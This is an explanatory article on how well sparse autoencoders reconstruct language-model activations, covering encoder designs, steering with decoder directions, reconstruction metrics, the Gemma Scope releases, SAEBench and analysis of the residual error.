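# How well sparse autoencoders reconstruct language-model activations, and what that limits in steering

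## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how can it steer a model without retraining?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a larger network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers train SAEs on language models mainly to find out what those models represent. Many of the directions correspond to recognisable subjects, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code. Adding one of them to the model's internal state while it runs can push its output towards that subject, which is one form of *steering*. The approximation is never exact, and the error affects which behaviours this kind of steering can produce.

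### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each perform a calculation on every token. The vector of numbers a layer computes for a token is an *activation*. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that define these calculations. The weights then stay fixed across prompts, while the activations change with the text.

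Each token also has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

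Because each layer passes on information by adding to the activations, anyone with access to the running model can add a vector too. A vector added at layer 20 reaches layer 21 and all later layers just as layer 19's output does. This is how steering works on a *fixed model*, one whose weights stay the same. Steering changes only the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the text. Once the vector is no longer added, the model behaves as it did before.

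### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

To add a useful vector, one has to know which vectors mean something. *Neurons* are the individual units in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and sit between the attention layers that move information from token to token. They are often poor candidates because a single neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. Turning it up would presumably turn up all four together.

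The coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to stand for anything.

The usual explanation for the mixing is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out how this could happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature gets its own direction, but the directions are not exactly at right angles, so features interfere with one another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a strength of 5 along one looks like a strength of 0.5 along the other. A network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely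 interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out small spurious values.

The researchers demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in the same two dimensions, where they overlapped.

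It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a neuron can mix concepts for other reasons. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict the next token with certainty there, but must assign equal probability to three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,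 or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron, even though this model has no superposition.

Before the explanation was settled, researchers stopped using neurons as the basic unit and began learning directions from the activations, with many more directions than dimensions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) dispute that move in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, arguing that neurons are a stronger basis for interpretation than the field has commonly assumed.

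### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and produces a longer vector $z$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one *latent*, and $m$ is the *dictionary width*. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general form that covers the main variants:

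$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is used to score one latent. This score, called the *pre-activation*, is the row's dot product with the activation $x$ plus an offset from the learned vector $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each latent that stays on adds its *decoder direction* $d_j$, multiplied by its value $z_j$, to the reconstruction. For example, if only latents 7 and 4,012 are on for a token, with values 3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + 3d_7 + 1.5d_{4012}$. The reconstruction error is $x$ minus the reconstruction.

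Real dictionaries are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The widest has about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 of them are active per token. The average number of active latents per token is called the SAE's *L0*.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

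$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Sparsity makes the learned directions informative. An SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy $x$ perfectly with almost any set of directions if it could use them all at once. When it can use only a few at a time, it does best with directions that recur in the data. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given width and training method, more sparsity typically reduces fidelity. Even a well-trained SAE therefore has some reconstruction error.

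The language model's weights do not change, and its activations serve only as training data for the SAE. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. Some latents permanently stop firing during training and are called "dead". About 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent SAE were dead, which left roughly 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that revives dead latents.

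The loss does not take meaning into account, so latents are labelled after training. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. Many papers call the latents "features", but it is useful to keep that word for what the language model itself represents, which a latent may not capture accurately.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

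The encoder often gives a latent a score slightly above zero when the corresponding feature is absent, partly because the directions overlap. An SAE has to discard these false positives without damaging the real signals, and the three common designs do this differently.

The oldest uses a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an *L1 penalty*, the sum of all the latent values. The penalty is easy to train with, but it grows with the size of the values as well as with how many are nonzero. In the simplest case, the activation is exactly $a$ times one decoder direction of length 1. The loss for a latent value $z$ is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a true strength of 5 becomes 4, and a true strength of 0.8 becomes zero. Researchers call this systematic underestimation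 *shrinkage*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured it by the size of the reconstructions in a small model and found that it gets worse as $\lambda$ rises. An SAE could also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making its latent values tiny and its decoder directions long. Designers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or by multiplying each value by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

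*TopK*, the design that Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone and the surviving values do not shrink. A score of 0.8 survives on a token where fewer than $k$ latents score higher, but is set to zero on a token where $k$ or more do. Every token gets $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is.

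*JumpReLU*, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents, so large values are penalized no more than small ones, and the number can vary from token to token. This penalty makes training difficult because a count changes in jumps, so a small shift in a threshold usually changes nothing and provides no gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead used an artificial gradient that acts only on scores within a narrow window around the threshold, and they showed that averaging it over many activations estimates the true gradient of the expected loss.

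The table applies each rule to four invented scores from a single token. Only the first reflects a feature that is really there.

| Rule | Score 5.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.3 | Score −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 1 under L1 training | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

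A ReLU can remove the false positives only by lowering every score, including the genuine one. TopK leaves the genuine value intact but lets one false positive through in this example, because it keeps a fixed number of latents and only one is genuine. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the threshold determines whether a latent is on without changing how strongly it activates.

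### Steering with one direction

In its simplest form, steering with an SAE takes one line:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

To steer a model, someone picks a latent whose label matches the behaviour they want, runs the model up to the layer on which the SAE was trained, and adds $\alpha$ times that latent's decoder direction, $d_j$, to the residual stream. The remaining layers then run on the altered vector. $\alpha$ sets the *steering strength*, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Both *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a paper on sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, use this rule. Once someone has chosen the latent, the rule needs only $d_j$ from the SAE and does not use the encoder or the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

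The encoder also has a vector for each latent, but the decoder direction is the natural one to add when steering because it is what the SAE puts into the activation when it detects the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the encoder detects concepts and the decoder generates them. To detect a concept well, the encoder has to discount everything that might be mistaken for it, so the encoder's weights need not resemble the concept.

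The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published SAEs for the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value (*clamping*, which is similar to adding a fixed amount), the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, includes examples in which the model suggests spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and writes a love story about a car that longs to cross it on a foggy day. Anthropic produced this behavior without a hidden instruction in the prompt or further training.

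The demonstration was memorable but crude, since the bridge turned up in most replies whether or not it was relevant. A less famous test by Templeton and colleagues is more informative about control. They had found a latent that was active on many kinds of programming error, but this alone did not establish that it affected the model's behaviour, so they clamped it. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

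### Where imperfect reconstruction could get in the way

Imperfect reconstruction could limit steering by corrupting the activations passed to later layers. Some methods edit $\hat{x}$ and feed it back in place of $x$, and unless they add the reconstruction error back, later layers lose the information the SAE failed to reconstruct. The dictionary can also lack a direction needed for steering. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs among the SAE's 34 million latents.

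The dictionary can also supply a direction whose effect does not match its label. Labels usually describe when a latent switches on, which the encoder determines, while steering depends on how the decoder direction affects later layers. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that ordinary training alone can make decoder directions diverge widely from the encoder's behaviour.

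## How is reconstruction measured, and how good is it now?

Researchers mainly measure reconstruction either by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals or by inserting the rebuilt activations into the running model and measuring how much its predictions change. Today's public SAEs still leave a clear error by either method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tested 44 of them and found that they left between 5% and 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. That range reflects differences in model, layer, width and sparsity as well as in SAE quality.

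### Measuring error in the activations

The simplest measure is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the squared length of the reconstruction error averaged over many tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer, so an MSE of 5 could be negligible in one place and enormous in another.

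The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) removes this problem by dividing the error by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0, and always predicting the average activation gives 1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that the FVU can exceed 1 if the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average. Some papers report *variance explained* instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

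FVU is a ratio of squared distances, so a modest FVU can mean a fairly long error vector. With an FVU of 0.2, the typical error is about 45% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation, since the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45.

Some papers also don't subtract $\bar{x}$, which makes the error look smaller. Suppose the average squared length of the activations is 100, half of it due to the average vector, and the squared error is 10. The error is then 10% of the average squared length but 20% of the variance. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses both conventions, training on an uncentred error and evaluating with a centred one.

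FVU weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much later layers rely on it. A small error in a direction they rely on heavily could therefore affect the model's output more than a large error in one they barely use.

Papers usually report L0, the average number of latents active per token, next to the error. An average doesn't show how much the number varies between tokens. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 50 might use 10 latents on one token and 90 on another. L0 also doesn't measure whether the latents mean anything.

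### Measuring the effect on predictions

A language model's *cross-entropy loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. To test an SAE, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace each $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and run the remaining layers. The increase in cross-entropy is the *added loss*, which many papers call "delta loss".

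*Loss recovered* converts this into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from removing the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE's reconstructions look much better than they are. In an invented example, a model's normal loss is 2.50. Setting the activations to zero (*zero ablation*) raises the loss to 12.00, while replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 2.69. The SAE has therefore recovered 9.31 of a possible 9.50, or 98%. But the reconstructions still add 0.19 to the loss, which lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from 8.2% to 6.8%. Large differences in model size often produce fairly small differences in loss, so a much smaller model might achieve 2.69 without any SAE. Gao and colleagues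 described the added loss of their GPT-4 SAE by giving the training compute of a weaker model with the same loss.

Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs, gives test results for an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). The loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 after ablation, which gives a score of 0.99. A model that spread its probability evenly over 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma 2's vocabulary, would have a loss of about 12.45. The SAE is therefore being scored against a baseline about as bad as a model that has learned nothing, so almost any usable reconstruction will score well.

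The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *SharedSAE* replaces the activations with their average instead of with zeros. If that raised the loss to only 7.00 in the invented example, the same SAE would score 96%.

Added loss doesn't require choosing an ablation, but it can be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that inserting reconstructions lowered the loss on every Llama and Qwen model it tested (0.5 to 8 billion parameters), so loss recovered was above 1. Lieberum and colleagues also found some cases of lower loss on users' prompts when they inserted SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that chat training had not trained the model to predict what users write, so inserting an SAE could improve those predictions by accident. A negative added loss does not mean that the reconstruction is faithful, because the model's predictions have still changed.

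The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures that change directly, by comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$, and $q(t)$ is its probability with the reconstruction inserted. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the model originally gives 50% to the correct token and 40% and 10% to two alternatives, and the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the alternatives. The cross-entropy on that token does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42.

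For the SAE on Neuronpedia, the KL divergence is 0.10 with the SAE and 10.06 with ablation. Like added loss, KL divergence is averaged over ordinary text. A rare behaviour, such as refusing a request, contributes very little to the average, so an SAE could distort it badly and still have a low KL divergence.

### How L0 and width affect the error

Reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, because each extra active latent adds another term to the sum that approximates $x$. Delisle and Tan measured FVU in a set of SAEs for layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 16,000 latents. FVU was 25% at an L0 of 35 and 18% at an L0 of 127, so almost four times as many active latents removed only about a quarter of the error.

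A wider dictionary also lowers the error, because a larger set of directions is more likely to include ones that suit a given token's activation. Delisle and Tan report the FVU for two OpenAI SAEs trained on GPT-2, both using 32 latents per token. It is 17.7% with about 32,000 latents in the dictionary and 14.6% with about 128,000.

Neither change necessarily makes an SAE more useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. It could do so by memorising a separate direction for each activation, which would explain nothing. Real SAEs show a milder version of this called *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one. Lieberum and colleagues take this as a sign that wide SAEs do not always use their extra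 capacity to cover more features.

A single error figure is hard to interpret without the SAE's L0 and width. Researchers usually train several SAEs at different levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. One method reconstructs better than another if its error is lower at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend making this comparison at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

### Why the layer, tokens and text must also match

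The same SAE can have very different FVUs in different tests. Delisle and Tan evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and got an FVU of 2.4% on text cut into 128-token chunks and 11.9% with contexts of 2,049 tokens.

The difference comes mainly from *massive activations*, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first. Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so these tokens can put most of the variance along a single direction. The effect is stronger with short contexts, because first tokens make up a larger share of the data.

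If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Delisle and Tan call the error in all the other directions *content FVU*. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so when $w$ is large, the first term is near zero and the second has little weight. Their own SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. For the Pythia SAE, content FVU was 19% with short contexts and 18% with long ones, so it varied much less than the usual FVU.

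Content FVU can also be a better guide than total FVU to how reconstructions affect the model's predictions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations before training so that no single direction dominated. The resulting SAE had 2.4 times the total error of the standard one, but its content FVU was 20% instead of 32%, and the model's loss with reconstructions inserted was 2.46 instead of 2.50. In GPT-2, however, the same treatment slightly reduced content FVU and slightly increased the loss.

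Dropping the unusual tokens from the test can also hide errors. Delisle and Tan trained other GPT-2 SAEs without these tokens, and they matched the standard SAEs on ordinary tokens. But with reconstructions inserted at every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs. The model relies on its massive activations to direct attention, and the SAEs trained without them reconstructed them badly.

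Reconstruction error varies with position even apart from the first token. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero at the start of a passage and rose quickly over the next few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising before levelling off. The harm from inserting the SAEs also depended on the kind of text. Among the datasets they tried, it was least on formulaic mathematics problems and greatest on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. They suspect that the SAEs had seen mostly English in training.

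A fair comparison between two SAEs requires the same L0, layer, token positions and text, but published results often differ in several of these at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises treating reported differences between SAE designs as reference points, not established rules.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

The most complete public collections of SAEs come from Google DeepMind. The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. It includes more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

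McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, which was released in December 2025 according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page. It covers every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. Each layer has JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents and target L0s of 10 or 100. At roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, SAEs are available with three L0 targets (10, 50 and 150), and those for the residual stream have up to about 1 million latents.

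The release also includes several types of model related to SAEs. *Transcoders* predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Crosscoders* share one set of latents across several layers. *Cross-layer transcoders*, available for the two smallest models, predict the outputs of many MLP layers together. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the SAEs for the chat models, and a few SAEs to reduce KL divergence as well as squared error.

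Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding latents linked to behavioural traits, including for steering. Other SAEs have lower reconstruction error, which falls as the number of latents and L0 increase.

The table gives Delisle and Tan's measurements for residual-stream SAEs from both collections. They used Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and excluded the special tokens that mark where a text starts and ends.

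| Language model | Layer | Width | L0 | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (2024 SAEs) | 6 | 64k | 61 | 15% | 16% |
| | 12 | 64k | 74 | 18% | 22% |
| | 22 | 64k | 64 | 21% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024 SAEs) | 9 | 128k | 49 | 17% | 18% |
| | 21 | 128k | 58 | 18% | 27% |
| | 35 | 128k | 51 | 22% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B (2025 SAEs) | 7 | 64k | 57 | 5% | 11% |
| | 13 | 64k | 60 | 11% | 25% |
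| | 22 | 64k | 62 | 17% | 23% |

In the middle of the network, the newer SAEs have a much lower total FVU, at 11% against 18% for both Gemma 2 models. Their content FVU is 25%, which is no better than the 22% for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is imperfect because the language models differ and the older SAE uses 14 more latents per token, but it gives little reason to think that middle-layer reconstruction improved greatly between the two releases. The early layer of Gemma 3 1B does have a lower error on both measures.

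In all three models, the earliest tested layer has the lowest content FVU. Total FVU rises with depth throughout the table, but content FVU sometimes peaks in the middle. Other models may not follow this pattern. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that added loss in Qwen3-1.7B did not rise or fall steadily with depth for either residual-stream or MLP SAEs.

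The choice of site has a clearer effect. In both Gemma Scope releases, FVU was about the same at all three sites, but residual-stream SAEs consistently increased the model's loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because each attention or MLP layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream. If an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream, an error half as long as that output is a twentieth as long as the stream. The same relative error in the stream itself would be half as long as the stream and would affect everything that later layers receive.

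There is less evidence on how model size affects reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues plot the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction only for the 1B model, so their paper does not show how error changes from 270M to 27B. The Gemma 2 figures suggest that a larger model needs a wider dictionary. In the middle layer of the 2B model, an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 82 had a content FVU of 26%. In the 9B model, an SAE of the same width had a content FVU of 28%, even with a higher L0 of 127. Another SAE for the 9B model, with eight times as many latents and an L0 of 110, had a content FVU of 23%.

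### What SAEBench added

An SAE can have low reconstruction error even if its latents are not meaningful or do not each stand for a single concept. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test these properties. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, and compared the loss-recovered score with seven other measures.

Three of these examine what the latents represent. Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent, then tests whether the description predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents can identify a known concept, such as a person's profession. The absorption test looks for latents with arbitrary gaps. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may fail to activate on certain S words because more specific latents activate instead.

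The other four change latents and measure the effects. RAVEL checks whether this can alter one fact about something while leaving others intact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French. The unlearning test checks whether it can suppress dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier that picks up on both of two attributes, such as profession and gender, then switches off latents to remove the unwanted one. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the latents for one category damages only that category's classifier.

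The scores only partly tracked reconstruction quality. The ReLU design had the worst loss recovered and also did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which the first latents have to give a usable reconstruction on their own and later ones add detail. They reconstructed less well than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures.

Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs it worsened absorption and SCR. Raising L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, but often made latents harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

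Later work casts doubt on some of these scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, and one version of TPP varied by 23% of its average value. SCR and TPP scores based on switching off 500 latents also got worse as SAEs were trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either measure to judge SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had reported margins of 30% to 40% for Matryoshka SAEs on SCR and absorption. Random variation is too small to explain the SCR margin, but it is doubtful that a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

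RAVEL's overall score was more consistent, varying by only 0.2% between repeats, so the Matryoshka SAEs' lead there is stronger evidence that better reconstruction does not always mean better separation of concepts. Chanin also compared four very similar Matryoshka variants on 34 scores. Only seven scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. This precision helps explain why researchers still rely on reconstruction error, even though it does not test whether the latents are meaningful.

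## What is in the part that is not reconstructed?

The reconstruction error is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation, so researchers can analyse it in the same way. Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula using only the original activation can predict most of the variation in the error's size and a substantial part of the error vector itself, so the error is far from random. Some of it probably consists of features that do not have a latent yet, and a wider dictionary could add latents for them. The rest is harder to remove, and researchers can only partly explain what it contains.

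### Predicting the error from the activation

The experiments covered 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 activations from a large, mixed body of text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest. They scored each regression by $R^2$, the share of the variance that its predictions account for.

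They first predicted the squared length of the error:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \approx a \cdot x + c$$

Here $a$ is a learned vector and $c$ a learned constant. They report an $R^2$ of 70% to 95%, although their layer-by-layer results are lower for the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse.

A simple example shows how a linear formula can predict a squared length. Suppose the error consists of two missing features, at right angles to each other and to everything else in the activation. Each is either off or on at a fixed strength, 3 for the first and 2 for the second. The squared length of the error is then 9 when only the first is on, 4 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are. If $a$ is 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, $a \cdot x$ also equals 9, 4 and 13 in these cases,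 so the prediction is exact. Real features vary in strength and overlap, which makes the prediction approximate. We would therefore expect a high $R^2$ if much of the error were a sum of features that the SAE had missed.

The second regression predicted the whole error vector:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + c$$

$B$ is a square matrix, and $c$ is now a vector. The $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as SAEs became wider or used more latents per token. A matrix can predict the error if missing features lie in directions that the existing latents barely use, because it can pick out that part of the activation and copy it. A matrix could also predict some of the error just by correcting the length, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If that were the main explanation, the matrix's output would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the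 activation, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues summarize the second result as showing that about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this figure is an average over coordinates and may differ from the predictable share of the total error. For example, if a regression predicts 90% of the variance in a coordinate with variance 9 and 10% in a coordinate with variance 1, the average is 50%, but it predicts 82% of the total variance.

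### Nonlinear FVU and the three parts of the error

The next step is to add the predicted error to the reconstruction and see how much variance is still unexplained. Engels and colleagues call this the *nonlinear FVU*:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + c\big)$$

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20. If half of the error's variance can be predicted linearly from the activation, removing that half leaves a nonlinear FVU of 0.10. "Nonlinear" here means only that the best linear formula could not predict this part from the activation. It could still include ordinary linear features, such as ones that overlap with features the SAE has already learned.

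To explain where the two parts might come from, Engels, Smith and Tegmark model an activation as a sum of sparse linear features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. If an SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, and has learned them imperfectly, its error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)$$

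where $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its strength, and the hats mark the SAE's versions of them. The first sum contains the features that have no latent. The last contains the mistakes the SAE makes about features it has learned, which the paper calls *introduced* error. The proposal is that the linearly predictable part consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the unpredictable part is mostly introduced error.

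Nobody can observe these terms directly, so Engels and colleagues estimated them by comparing SAEs of different widths, all with an L0 of about 60, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Total FVU fell as width grew, and they fitted a curve that levels off above zero, consistent with the constant term that Gao and colleagues needed in their scaling law. Nonlinear FVU stayed roughly flat. These results give a way to divide the error into three parts, shown here for the invented SAE, assuming its curve levels off at 0.16.

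| Part of the error | How to estimate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Current FVU minus the level where the curve flattens | 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 |
| Linear error | That level minus the nonlinear FVU | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Nonlinear error | The nonlinear FVU | 0.10 |

An extremely wide SAE would eliminate only the error from absent features. The curve fitted to the real SAEs, as Shi and colleagues quote it, implies an FVU of about 31% with 16,000 latents and 22% with 1 million, and it levels off at 18.6%. Delisle and Tan measured lower FVUs for similar SAEs, but on short passages, which are easier to reconstruct.

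### Does the nonlinear part have a floor?

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error hardly changed across Gemma Scope's range of SAE widths, so extra width seems unable to reduce it. If this error consisted of missing features, it should shrink as an SAE gains latents and learns more of them.

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that a larger SAE did. When Engels and colleagues divided the error on a sample of tokens into its two parts, the predictable part shrank as the SAE got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant.

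The floor is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an SAE wide enough to reach it, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one middle layer in each of two models. At the other layers examined, two in each Gemma model, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width increased, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. In the middle layers, nonlinear FVU stayed constant across widths only for a fixed L0, and allowing more active latents per token lowered it.

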